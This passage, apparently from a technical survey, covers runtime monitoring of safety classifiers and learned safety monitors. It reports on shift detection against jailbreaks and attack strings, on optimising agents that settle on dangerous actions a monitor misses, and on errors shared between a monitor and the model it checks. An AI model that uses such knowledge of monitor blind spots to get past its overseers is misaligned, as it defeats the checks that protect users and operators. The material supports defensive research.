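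With this approach, nobody has to list every possible fault. A stuck fin shows up as movement that doesn't fit the model, whether or not anyone anticipated it. But the monitors that check the assumptions also rely on assumptions, including that the calibration runs resemble the present one. Some certificates can be checked more directly. If the car's $B$ rises during full braking, the brakes are weaker than the proof assumed. Sequential tests can check for such violations as data arrives.

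### Why harmful text is different

These methods can hardly be used for monitors that judge whether text is harmful. A proof requires an exact definition of the unsafe set and a model of what leads to it. For a car, "touching the wall" is a condition on one number, but "unsafe" text is defined only by a written policy and labelled examples. A proof could therefore at best show that the monitor agrees with whoever applied the labels, including their mistakes. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* similarly notes that a shield can keep a system out of states marked "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly. Whether a text leads to harm also depends on what its readers do, and nobody has a model of readers that could support a proof.

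Some rules for software agents have exact definitions, such as "never write outside this folder" or "send money only to accounts on this list". Ordinary access controls can enforce these without a learned monitor, as long as they cover every way the agent could act. Questions that depend on what the user meant need a classifier, because no formal specification records the user's intent. One example is whether a request to "clean up old branches" covers a colleague's unfinished work.

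## Detect when the conditions of the test no longer hold

An error rate measured last month applies to this month's cases only if they resemble the ones in the test. If they don't, the monitor keeps producing verdicts as before. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) gives the example of a classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 80%. The drop isn't visible until someone supplies correct labels, which can take days or weeks.

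Engineers tend to monitor changes in the data as a stand-in for accuracy, because correct labels are often missing at run time (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 works). *SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues) proposed using such changes to decide whether a self-driving car should keep relying on its classifier or ask the driver to take over.

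### Comparing windows of scores

A common test compares the monitor's recent scores with reference scores from a period when it worked well. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

$$D=\max_x\left|F_{\text{recent}}(x)-F_{\text{ref}}(x)\right|,$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of scores at or below $x$. Suppose the reference scores are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, and the recent ones are 0.04, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.80. Four of the five reference scores are at or below 0.10, but only one of the recent ones is. The gap there is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and no other value of $x$ gives a larger one, so $D=0.6$.

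A gap of at least 0.6 would occur by chance 36% of the time with five scores in each group, while a gap of at least 0.2 would occur only about 4% of the time with 100 in each.

That 4% applies to a single comparison. An operator who repeats the test after every case has many chances of a false alarm, and Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, warn that using one-off tests this way greatly inflates the false alarm rate. Leong solves this by simulating 50 streams without any shift, recording the largest $D$ in each, and setting the threshold near the top of those 50 values. The operator can then test repeatedly, but only over streams about as long as the simulated ones.

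### Comparing internal representations

Very different inputs can get the same scores. If a new kind of harmful message scores as low as harmless ones, $D$ stays small. A second test therefore compares the classifier's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes from each input before scoring it.

Maximum mean discrepancy does this with a similarity measure $k$, which is 1 for identical representations and close to 0 for distant ones. If $r$ and $r'$ are reference cases and $n$ and $n'$ are new ones,

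$$\text{MMD}^2=\operatorname{avg}k(r,r')+\operatorname{avg}k(n,n')-2\operatorname{avg}k(r,n).$$

If the average similarity is 0.8 within each group but 0.5 between them, the result is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.6. Without a shift, the similarity between the groups would also be about 0.8, and the result would be near zero.

In Leong's experiments, this test detected all 120 shifts as soon as it had a full window of 100 new cases. Its false alarm rate was between 0% and 10%, depending on the classifier, but each rate is based on only 30 windows. The test responds to any change in the representations, including harmless ones, so it seems better suited to prompting an investigation than to judging how serious a shift is.

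### Betting tests

A betting test lets the operator watch for as long as they like without losing control of false alarms. An imaginary gambler starts with \$1 and bets on each case that the scores have changed. If $s_t$ is the new score, $\mu_0$ the average score under the old conditions and $\lambda_t$ the size of the bet, the gambler's wealth is

$$W_t=W_{t-1}\big(1+\lambda_t(s_t-\mu_0)\big),\qquad W_0=1.$$

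The gambler must choose $\lambda_t$ before seeing $s_t$, and must keep it small enough that wealth can't become negative. While the average score stays at $\mu_0$, every bet is fair and the expected wealth remains \$1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever becoming rich:

$$\Pr\left(W_t\ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\ \text{ for some } t\right)\le\alpha.$$

To limit false alarms to 5%, the alarm sounds when the gambler's initial \$1 has grown to \$20. If more than 5% of unchanged streams ever reached \$20, a gambler who stopped there would average more than \$1, which is impossible in a fair game. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) stresses that this limit applies to the whole monitoring period, whereas an ordinary bound applies to each check separately.

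Suppose the old average is 0.1 and $\lambda_t$ is always 1. A score of zero reduces the gambler's wealth by 10%. If every score rises to 0.4, wealth grows by 30% per case and passes \$20 after 12 cases.

After months of betting, a gambler may have only a few cents left when the change comes, and would have to win back the losses before raising an alarm. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues therefore start a new \$1 bet at every case and add up the wealth from all the bets (*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, 2026). This changes the guarantee. A false alarm will come eventually, but with a threshold of \$10,000, the first one comes after at least 10,000 cases on average.

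These guarantees need the exact old average, which nobody knows. Zhou and colleagues estimate it from calibration cases and prove that the guarantee holds in the limit of a large calibration set. In their experiments, 30 cases were enough. The test's bets can also adapt, for instance when a language model reads recent cases and suggests what may have changed. On three real datasets, including one from an AI system that writes clinical notes, these adaptive tests found shifts faster than fixed ones at the same false alarm rate.

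The guarantee against false alarms can make a test less sensitive. In *Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time* (2026), a betting test caught between 17% and 67% of artificial shifts, depending on the data, while a sequential test without the guarantee caught 79% to 89%. Leong found that, when both tests had the same reference scores, a betting test needed an average of 36 cases to detect a shift and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needed 28. A betting test therefore makes most sense where false alarms cause serious problems and monitoring has no fixed end.

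### Four safety classifiers and five kinds of shift

Leong's main experiment applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to four classifiers that screen prompts for language models. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small networks with 86 million parameters each, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models with 8 and 9 billion. Each run began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 prompts of a new kind:

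- harmful prompts that another model had paraphrased
- prompts rewritten in Singlish, a mixed language spoken in Singapore
- harmful passages inside long, harmless texts
- jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) from public collections
- harmful prompts with a string of characters added by an automated attack

Leong ran every combination of classifier and shift 20 times with a window of 100 scores and 20 times with a window of 200, for a total of 800 runs. A run counted as a detection only if the alarm came after the switch and a matching stream without a shift set off no alarm. By this standard the test succeeded in 694 runs, or 86.8%. Every shifted stream eventually set off the alarm, but the other 106 runs failed because the alarm came before the switch or the unshifted stream set it off as well.

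With the smaller window, the alarm came about 40 cases after the switch on average. The delay depended on both the classifier and the shift, as these averages over the two window sizes show:

| Classifier | Paraphrases | Singlish | Long texts | Jailbreaks | Attack strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 |
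| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

The column for long texts is misleading. The program cut every text to 1,000 characters, so in 200 of the 300 examples the classifiers received only the harmless text around the harmful passage.

The bigger limitation is that these results show the test detecting changes in scores, which can happen without any loss of accuracy. The streams went from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so a classifier that labelled every new prompt correctly would also have set off the alarm, probably sooner, because its scores would have changed the most. The test can also miss classifier errors. In a small extra experiment with 22 attacked prompts that DeBERTa had wrongly scored as safe, the scores mostly looked like those of harmless prompts, and the test failed to detect the shift in 38 of 40 runs.

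An abrupt and complete switch is also easier to notice than most real changes. In a simulation where only some of the new cases were shifted, the test caught 80% of shifts only once the shifted cases made up about 20% of traffic. A running total of small deviations, similar to the alarm that Sandoval and Topcu built for their probes, could detect a 4% share, but only after about 930 cases.

Ordinary variety in traffic can also cause false alarms. Leong assembled 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including creative writing, code and long conversations, to resemble the traffic of a real service. DeBERTa's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on this traffic, and setting the threshold on a sample of it lowered the rate to 2.6%. The running total showed almost no change in one run and gave constant false alarms in another. An operator should therefore set the threshold using their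 own traffic, not the classifier's training data.

### Reweighting the calibration set and how it can fail

After an alarm, an operator may hope to correct the old calibration set instead of collecting a new one. Weighted conformal prediction gives each calibration case $x$ the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

which is how much more common such a case has become. Suppose 10% of a car monitor's calibration cases were in fog, and 40% of its cases now are. Each foggy case then counts as 0.4/0.1 = 4 cases, and each clear one as 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. The operator sets the threshold as before, but on the weighted cases.

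Reweighting restores the conformal guarantee if the weights are correct and only the mix of inputs has changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that estimating performance this way assumes that the relation between inputs and labels hasn't changed. If worn brakes have made the same speed and distance more dangerous, no set of weights will reveal it. Reweighting also can't help with a kind of input that the calibration set doesn't contain.

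*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines reweighting with a betting test, so that it adjusts to mild shifts and raises an alarm only for severe ones. The paper's example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's age. If the patients become somewhat younger, the method reweights and raises no alarm, but it does raise one if they become much older than any in the training data. It also raises an alarm if a new microbe starts making children severely ill. In that case, a separate test on the inputs alone finds no change, so the operator learns that the relation between age and illness has changed. The method needs the correct label for each new case, which hospitals eventually get but a service that screens text usually doesn't.

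Leong tried reweighting without new labels. The method returned every label that was still plausible for a prompt, and aimed to include the correct one 90% of the time. To estimate the weights, Leong trained a simple classifier to tell old prompts from new ones using their internal representations. On the paraphrased prompts, it helped only one of the four safety classifiers:

| Classifier | Correct label included before the shift | After the shift | After reweighting | Effective sample size, of 300 |
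|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 40% | 79% | 46 |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 37% | 37% | 300 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 18% | 19% | 300 |
| ShieldGemma | 92% | 19% | 20% | 300 |

Each representation had between 768 and 4,096 numbers, and the simple classifier had only a few hundred prompts to learn from, so it could separate old prompts from new ones perfectly. It gave every calibration case almost no chance of being new, so every weight fell to 0.1, the minimum Leong had allowed. Because the weights were all equal, weighting had no effect.

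Nothing in the output pointed to this failure. Engineers often check reweighting with the effective sample size,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which becomes small when a few cases carry most of the weight. Here it was 300 out of 300, which normally looks ideal.

Compressing the representations to 32 numbers before estimating the weights solved much of the problem. On the jailbreak prompts, the share of cases with the correct label included rose from 56% to 89% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69% to 90% for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, the weights became equal again. Another useful check is to split the old cases at random into pretend "old" and "new" groups. For Text-Moderation, the simple classifier separated these groups with 94% accuracy on its training data but did no better than guessing on cases it hadn't seen, because it had memorised the training cases without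 finding any real difference.

The test also broke the method's assumptions. All of the calibration prompts were harmless and all of the new ones counted as harmful, so even perfect weights would not have guaranteed the 90%.

### Empty replies that become scores

A monitor can also stop working because its token limit is too low. Some operators use a reasoning model as the monitor, and it generates hidden reasoning before it answers. Operators often limit the number of tokens (pieces of words) in a reply to save money, and the hidden reasoning counts towards that limit. If the reasoning uses all the tokens, the reply is empty, and the surrounding program may fill in a default score.

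Leong asked three reasoning models from 2025, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate the danger of 100 prompts. With a limit of 16 tokens, none of them returned a valid score. With a limit of 500, they returned valid scores for 99 or 100 of the prompts and separated harmful from harmless ones perfectly. Leong's program had at first read empty replies as 1.0, the most dangerous score, which made some models appear to flag everything. Reading them as zero instead would have let every harmful prompt through.

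The effect of a token limit between these extremes may be harder to notice. To return a valid score half the time, OpenAI's o3 needed 46 tokens on simple harmless prompts and 117 on harmful prompts with attack strings. At 80 tokens, it scored nearly all of the harmless prompts but only 13% of the harmful ones. A developer who tested that limit on everyday traffic would see almost no missing scores. The harmful prompts were also longer and odder, so the experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

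The program should record an empty or unreadable reply as a failure, count such failures separately, and never treat one as a "safe" verdict.

### Testing a barrier certificate while the system runs

A barrier certificate also depends on conditions that can change, such as how well a car's brakes work. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a betting test to check a certificate as the system runs.

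Their certificates are for systems with random disturbances. The function $B$ is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and must not rise on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[B(x_{t+1})\mid x_t\right]\le B(x_t).$$

The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most $B(x_0)$, for the same reason that a gambler who starts a fair game with little money is unlikely to ever build up a large sum. If $B(x_0)$ is 0.02, the chance is at most 2%.

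The monitor bets that $B$ is rising. After each step, it multiplies its wealth by $1+\lambda_t\big(B(x_{t+1})-B(x_t)\big)$. The bet size $\lambda_t$ is larger when recent steps show a steady rise and zero when they show a fall. The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches $1/\alpha$. A single jump in $B$ may be chance, but a persistent rise makes the wealth grow quickly.

If the certificate is valid, the chance of a false alarm during a run is at most $\alpha$. This bound applies to each run separately, so an operator who wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm in 100 runs must set $\alpha$ to 0.05% for each run. The monitor needs no model of the system and no calibration set.

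Cao and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting states, with $\alpha$ at 5%. On two systems with valid certificates, the highest false alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9%. They then invalidated one system's certificate by adding a disturbance partway through each run, and the alarm rate exceeded 5% for 82% of the starting states. On a third system, whose certificate was wrong from the start, the alarm rate exceeded 5% for 79% of the starting states.

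An alarm is evidence against the certificate, but it doesn't mean the system is about to become unsafe. With a stricter early threshold, the disturbed system set off the alarm in 47% of runs, none of which became unsafe. A system can also become unsafe without an alarm, since a valid certificate allows for some risk.

Stopping when the alarm sounds can still prevent harm. The researchers gave a robot arm three tasks and introduced faults such as rotated commands or a constant sideways push. Without the monitor, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs (46%). With the monitor's alarm set to lock the arm's joints, that fell to 19 (11%). In some of those 19 runs, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up to trigger the alarm.

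To get this result, they lowered the threshold early in each run, which weakened the guarantee. With $\alpha$ at 10%, the false alarm rate could have been as high as 27%, although no fault-free run set off the alarm. With the ordinary threshold, the arm left the workspace in 22% of faulty runs.

### What an alarm or its absence tells an operator

An alarm from a shift test means that the old error rates are no longer well supported. The monitor may have become worse, stayed the same or improved. Podkopaev and Ramdas call a shift benign if it doesn't raise the error rate by more than a chosen tolerance. If a car is driven on empty roads more often, for example, its monitor's scores will change, but the monitor may make fewer mistakes.

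The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) explains that without labels, a test can detect only shifts that change the inputs. In an example from *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), the relation between inputs and labels gradually changed, and the classifier's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. Neither the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test nor a similar measure reliably raised an alarm.

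Measuring accuracy directly requires fresh labels, but some methods try to estimate errors without them. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) aims to raise an alarm only when the error rate gets worse. But Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, object that the guarantees of such methods assume the model is well calibrated, which is difficult to check and may stop being true after a shift.

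Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of expert labels needed by combining them with cheaper labels, such as a language model's. Suppose a language model labels 10,000 recent cases, and the monitor's verdicts disagree with 6% of those labels. Experts label another 200 cases and find that the monitor is wrong in 9% of them, while the language model's labels give an error rate of 7% for the same 200. The language model's labels understate the error rate by about two points, so adding two points to the original 6% gives a corrected estimate of 8%. This estimate is unbiased even if the language model labels poorly, but then the method saves little expert work.

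### How many cases to label after an alarm

For the miss rate, the number of unsafe cases in the sample matters far more than its total size. A reasonable rule is to draw cases at random from those that arrived after the change, and to label them until 100 are unsafe. The table assumes that the monitor missed 10% of unsafe cases in its original test:

| Unsafe cases labelled | Misses needed to conclude that the rate has risen | Chance of a wrong conclusion if it is still 10% | Chance of noticing if it is now 20% |
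|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6 | 3% | 38% |
| 50 | 10 | 2% | 56% |
| 100 | 16 | 4% | 87% |
| 200 | 28 | 4% | 99% |

With 25 unsafe cases, the operator would probably overlook a doubling of the miss rate. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) found a similar pattern for tests that run continuously. When the share of positive cases caught fell by 20 percentage points, the chance of detecting the drop was 19% with about 25 labelled positives after the change and 85% with about 250.

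If the operator finds 16 or more misses, the old miss rate no longer holds, and the 100 unsafe cases can serve as a new calibration set. For a 10% conformal bound, the new threshold is the 91st score, counting from the most dangerous. If there are ten misses, the exact 95% interval for the miss rate is 5% to 18%, which is consistent with the old rate and rules out a doubling of it.

Finding 100 unsafe cases takes about 1,250 labels when 8% of cases are unsafe, but about 100,000 when one in 1,000 is, which is more than most operators can label. They can instead estimate an upper limit on the share of "safe" verdicts that are wrong, and sample more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose the monitor has called 10,000 recent cases safe, and 1,000 of these scored just below the threshold. The operator labels 300 of the 1,000 and finds 15 unsafe, which suggests about 50 misses in that group.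 They also label 300 of the other 9,000 and find none unsafe. By the rule of three, up to 1% of that group, or about 90 cases, could still be unsafe. The second sample is necessary because classifiers can score harmful content far below the threshold.

To check for false alarms, the operator labels a sample of "unsafe" verdicts. If 50 of 100 are correct, the true share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct is probably between 40% and 60%.

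Some shifts never set off an alarm, including some that the monitored system causes itself, so operators also need to label a small random sample on a regular schedule. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method uses the original labelled cases to calculate, once, an upper limit on the error rate in the original test. It then uses the new labels to calculate a lower limit on the average error rate since that test, and raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than the tolerance. The lower limit stays valid however often it is checked, so an operator can add ten labels a week and look at the result each time without increasing the overall chance of a false alarm.

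## Account for the monitored system's effect on the monitor's errors

Testers usually choose cases without regard to the monitor's errors, but the monitored system may seek out the cases that the monitor gets wrong. A controller or agent that pursues a goal determines which states and actions the monitor judges. If some dangerous actions earn high reward and blocked actions earn none, the system tends to settle on the dangerous actions that the monitor passes. This can happen even if the system has no information about how the monitor works.

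### How optimisation finds a monitor's misses

Suppose a monitor misses 5% of unsafe actions and wrongly blocks 1% of safe ones. If 10% of proposed actions are unsafe, then out of 1,000 proposals the monitor approves 5 unsafe actions and 891 safe ones. About 0.6% of the approved actions are unsafe.

Now suppose an optimiser proposes the most rewarding actions it can find, and 80% of those are unsafe. Out of 1,000 proposals, the monitor approves 40 unsafe actions and 198 safe ones, so about 17% of approved actions are unsafe. The monitor's error rates are the same as before, and only the base rate has changed.

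A system that searches through many options can do more damage. Suppose it considers 100 candidate actions at each decision, ten of them unsafe, and every unsafe one is more rewarding than any safe one. It takes the most rewarding candidate that the monitor approves. If the monitor's misses are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of the ten is

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%,$$

so the system acts unsafely in 40% of its decisions, although only 10% of the candidates are unsafe. With 1,000 candidates, 100 of them unsafe, the figure is over 99%.

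Some designs subtract a penalty from an action's value instead of blocking it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) relates the size of that penalty to how well an overseer separates harmful actions from a safe default. The system picks the action with the highest

$$U(a)-\lambda\,\Delta(a),$$

where $U$ is the action's usefulness, $\Delta$ is the overseer's warning signal and $\lambda$ is the weight on it. If no action is worth more than $B$ above the default, and every harmful action has a signal at least $\kappa$ above the default's, a weight of $B/\kappa$ is enough to make the default at least as attractive as any harmful action. With $B=10$ and $\kappa=0.5$, that weight is 20. If one harmful action has a signal of only 0.01, the weight has to be 1,000, which would also rule out many harmless actions that set off a faint signal. The result therefore depends on the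 overseer's worst miss, and its average accuracy is little help.

### Learning under a safety critic

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. To help the agent avoid danger, developers often train a second network, called a safety critic, to estimate the future cost or the chance of failure after each action. Training then rewards the agent only while the critic's estimate stays below a limit. The critic is a learned monitor, and its mistakes affect what the agent learns to do.

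Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, explain why those mistakes tend to make danger look smaller than it is. The critic's estimates contain noise, and training that looks for the lowest cost favours actions whose noise happens to be negative. If $Q(a)$ is the true cost of action $a$ and $\epsilon_a$ is noise that averages zero,

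$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_a\big(Q(a)+\epsilon_a\big)\right]\le\min_a Q(a).$$

Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower of the two estimates is 8 three times out of four, so it averages 9. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate is almost always 8. The critic then uses these low figures to estimate the cost of earlier states, so the error spreads to them. Dangerous states with high rewards look safe, so the agent enters them.

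Gao and colleagues compared critics' estimates with the average cost over 1,000 actual runs, for two established training methods. The estimates were consistently too low in several simulated environments. They then stored recent unsafe states and raised the estimated cost of any state that resembled one, which brought the estimates close to the true costs and reduced violations. Adding the same constant to every estimate, whether or not the state resembled an unsafe one, worked less well, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3.

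A gap in the training data is harder to repair than noise. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with two actions and a cost limit of zero. The safe action has no reward, while the unsafe one has a reward of 1 and a true cost of 1. The cost model's training data never included the unsafe event, so it predicts zero cost for both actions. When real violations occur, the training method raises the weight on predicted cost, but the penalty stays at zero because the predicted cost is zero. The weight grows without limit, and the agent keeps choosing the unsafe action. The cost model therefore has to detect a high share of the costly events in the states the agent actually visits.

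One precaution is to train the monitor to overestimate the chance of failure. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) does this with a critic, a learned model that estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure. Training raises the critic's estimates for actions the current agent would take and lowers them for actions already in the data, so the critic overestimates mainly for untried actions. If the critic rejects an action, the agent draws another, up to 100 times. On five simulated robot tasks, this approach led to up to 50% fewer catastrophic failures than earlier methods.

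Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, an updated agent's chance of failure is at most

$$\text{limit}+\text{sampling error}-\frac{\text{overestimate}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma c\sqrt{2\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The developer chooses the limit, the overestimate is how far the critic exaggerates danger on average, and $\gamma$ is the discount that makes later events count for less. The last term accounts for the change in the agent. It grows with $\delta$, the largest change that one update may make to the agent's behaviour, and with $c$, the most that the new behaviour alters expected cost in any state. The formula shows why small updates are safer, given that the critic learned from the old agent's experience. But it is a weak numerical guarantee, because with $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$ the last term is 1,400 times $c$.

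### Too much caution

A critic that overestimates danger everywhere can prevent the agent from learning its task. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) adds a multiple of the disagreement among several critics to their average estimate, and acknowledges that this narrows the range of behaviour the agent may adopt. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) explains that a pessimistic critic can also leave the agent without useful direction. The agent learns how to make an action safer by following the slope of the cost estimate, which is almost flat if the critic gives nearly everything a high cost.

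Their uncertainty-aware critic adds caution mainly where it is uncertain, and more where the predicted cost is above average. It measures uncertainty by how strongly each example would change the critic's parameters. For the most uncertain actions, it also fills in cost targets from similar actions with lower uncertainty. On one navigation task, the error in the slope was 0.10, compared with 0.58 for an ordinary critic and 1.95 for a pessimistic one.

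The effect on behaviour was less clear. In two tasks, a simulated car had to press buttons while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 5:

| Critic | Easier task: reward | Easier task: cost | Harder task: reward | Harder task: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.20 | 9.50 | 7.51 | 10.30 |
| Ordinary | 5.12 | 5.96 | 2.48 | 4.04 |
| Pessimistic | 5.48 | 5.57 | 6.45 | 6.49 |
| Uncertainty-aware | 6.38 | 6.01 | 7.69 | 6.32 |

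The uncertainty-aware critic allowed the highest reward on both tasks and cut costs by more than a third compared with no critic. But its average cost still exceeded the limit on both, and on four of the paper's six tasks overall. Only the ordinary critic met the limit on the harder task, and most of the reward was lost there. Costs varied widely, with standard deviations of 2 to 4.5 on these tasks, so the smaller differences between critics may not be meaningful.

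As an agent improves, it fails less often, so recent training data contain fewer failures. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, warn that a critic trained on such data can stop recognising old kinds of failure. For a simulated four-legged robot, they keep unsafe examples in a separate store and include a fixed share of them in every round of training.

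They also train several critics and average their estimates, with more emphasis on the most pessimistic ones. Suppose five critics put the robot's chance of staying upright at 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.70 and 0.60. The ordinary average is 0.84, but the average of the lowest two is 0.65. Using the lower figure protects against one overconfident critic. It can't help if the same kind of failure is missing from all five critics' training data, because they may then all give high figures.

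### When the controller changes

The monitor can become less effective even if nobody trains the controller against it. Engineers would like to test the two separately, then estimate the vehicle's accident rate by multiplying how often the controller causes a dangerous situation by the share of such situations the monitor fails to handle. This takes far less testing than measuring the accident rate of the whole vehicle, and after each software update they would only need to measure the controller again.

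Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether this works. They trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved five versions at successive stages of training. The monitor was a hand-written program that tracked obstacles with a laser sensor and applied the brakes, and it was the same for all five versions. Each version drove 2,400 trip scenarios without the monitor. The researchers then replayed the trips and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before each crash.

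The fifth version was the safest driver on its own, and the second was the next safest. With the monitor, their order reversed in all four traffic conditions:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, version 2 → 5 | Crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
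| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

With twice as many vehicles, version 5 caused 26% fewer crashes than version 2 without the monitor, but 18% more with it. An engineer who assumed that the monitor prevented the same share of crashes as before would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre for version 5, which is 39% below the actual figure of 0.174.

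Suppose that, without a monitor, a controller would cause 80 crashes that are easy for the monitor to prevent and 20 that are hard. The monitor misses 10% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones, so it prevents 76 crashes and 24 remain. Further training of the controller reduces the easy crashes to 20 and leaves the hard ones at 20. The monitor now prevents only 55% of crashes, but the vehicle is safer because just 18 remain. If the hard crashes had instead risen to 30, there would be 26 left, two more than before the training, even though the controller alone would cause half as many crashes.

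A fall in the share of crashes prevented therefore does not by itself prove harm, because the controller may only have learned to avoid the easy cases. The vehicle becomes more dangerous only if a kind of failure that the monitor handles badly becomes more common. This presumably happened between versions 2 and 5 in Terrosi and colleagues' experiment.

The car was early in its training and crashed every few kilometres, and the results come from a single training run. The set-up also didn't allow the monitor to cause crashes, for example by braking suddenly in front of another car. Terrosi and colleagues therefore present their figures as proof that the effect exists and make no claim about how common it is. Their monitor was not a learned one, but the arithmetic is the same for any monitor. A learned monitor has another weakness, because its training examples may come from an older controller.

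### When the monitor and the monitored model make the same mistakes

Developers often use one language model to check another. If both learned from similar data, they may fail on the same cases, and multiplying their error rates then gives far too low an estimate of how often both fail together.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation. Suppose two models judge the same unsafe actions, and let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares that each wrongly accepts. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

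$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Take an agent that wrongly accepts 10% of the unsafe actions open to it, and a monitor that misses 5% of all unsafe actions:

| Correlation of errors | Unsafe actions that both accept | Monitor's miss rate on the actions the agent accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 25% |
| 0.69 (highest possible) | 5% | 50% |

The last column shows what an operator experiences, since the monitor judges only the actions the agent proposes. A monitor with a 5% miss rate on a general test set could miss a quarter of this agent's unsafe actions.

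A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models judge whether statements were true. After adjusting for the models' tendency to answer "yes", they found an average correlation of 0.25 between the models' errors. Probes that read the models' internal activity had error correlations of about 0.28 or higher. The probes reduced the share of false statements that both members of a pair accepted, from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because they were more accurate.

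Choosing a monitor from a different developer or model family may not prevent many shared errors. In the same experiments, doing so lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 for one kind of probe, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For another kind, that share rose slightly. Improving the monitor's accuracy therefore seems at least as important as changing its family. These models judged fixed statements, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output.

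Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's answers. The researchers also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) confirms this pattern and reports that models from the same company agree more often when both are wrong. Models from different companies can also share errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

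Adding more monitors helps less than their number suggests. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses a panel of models to check product data, estimates the number of independent votes in a panel of $n$ judges as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho},$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. Its 21 judges had an average correlation of 0.36 and so were worth about 2.6 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.36, or 2.8. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar figure for nine judges from seven model families. That panel was barely better than its best member, and sometimes worse, whereas the 21-judge panel did outperform each of its members.

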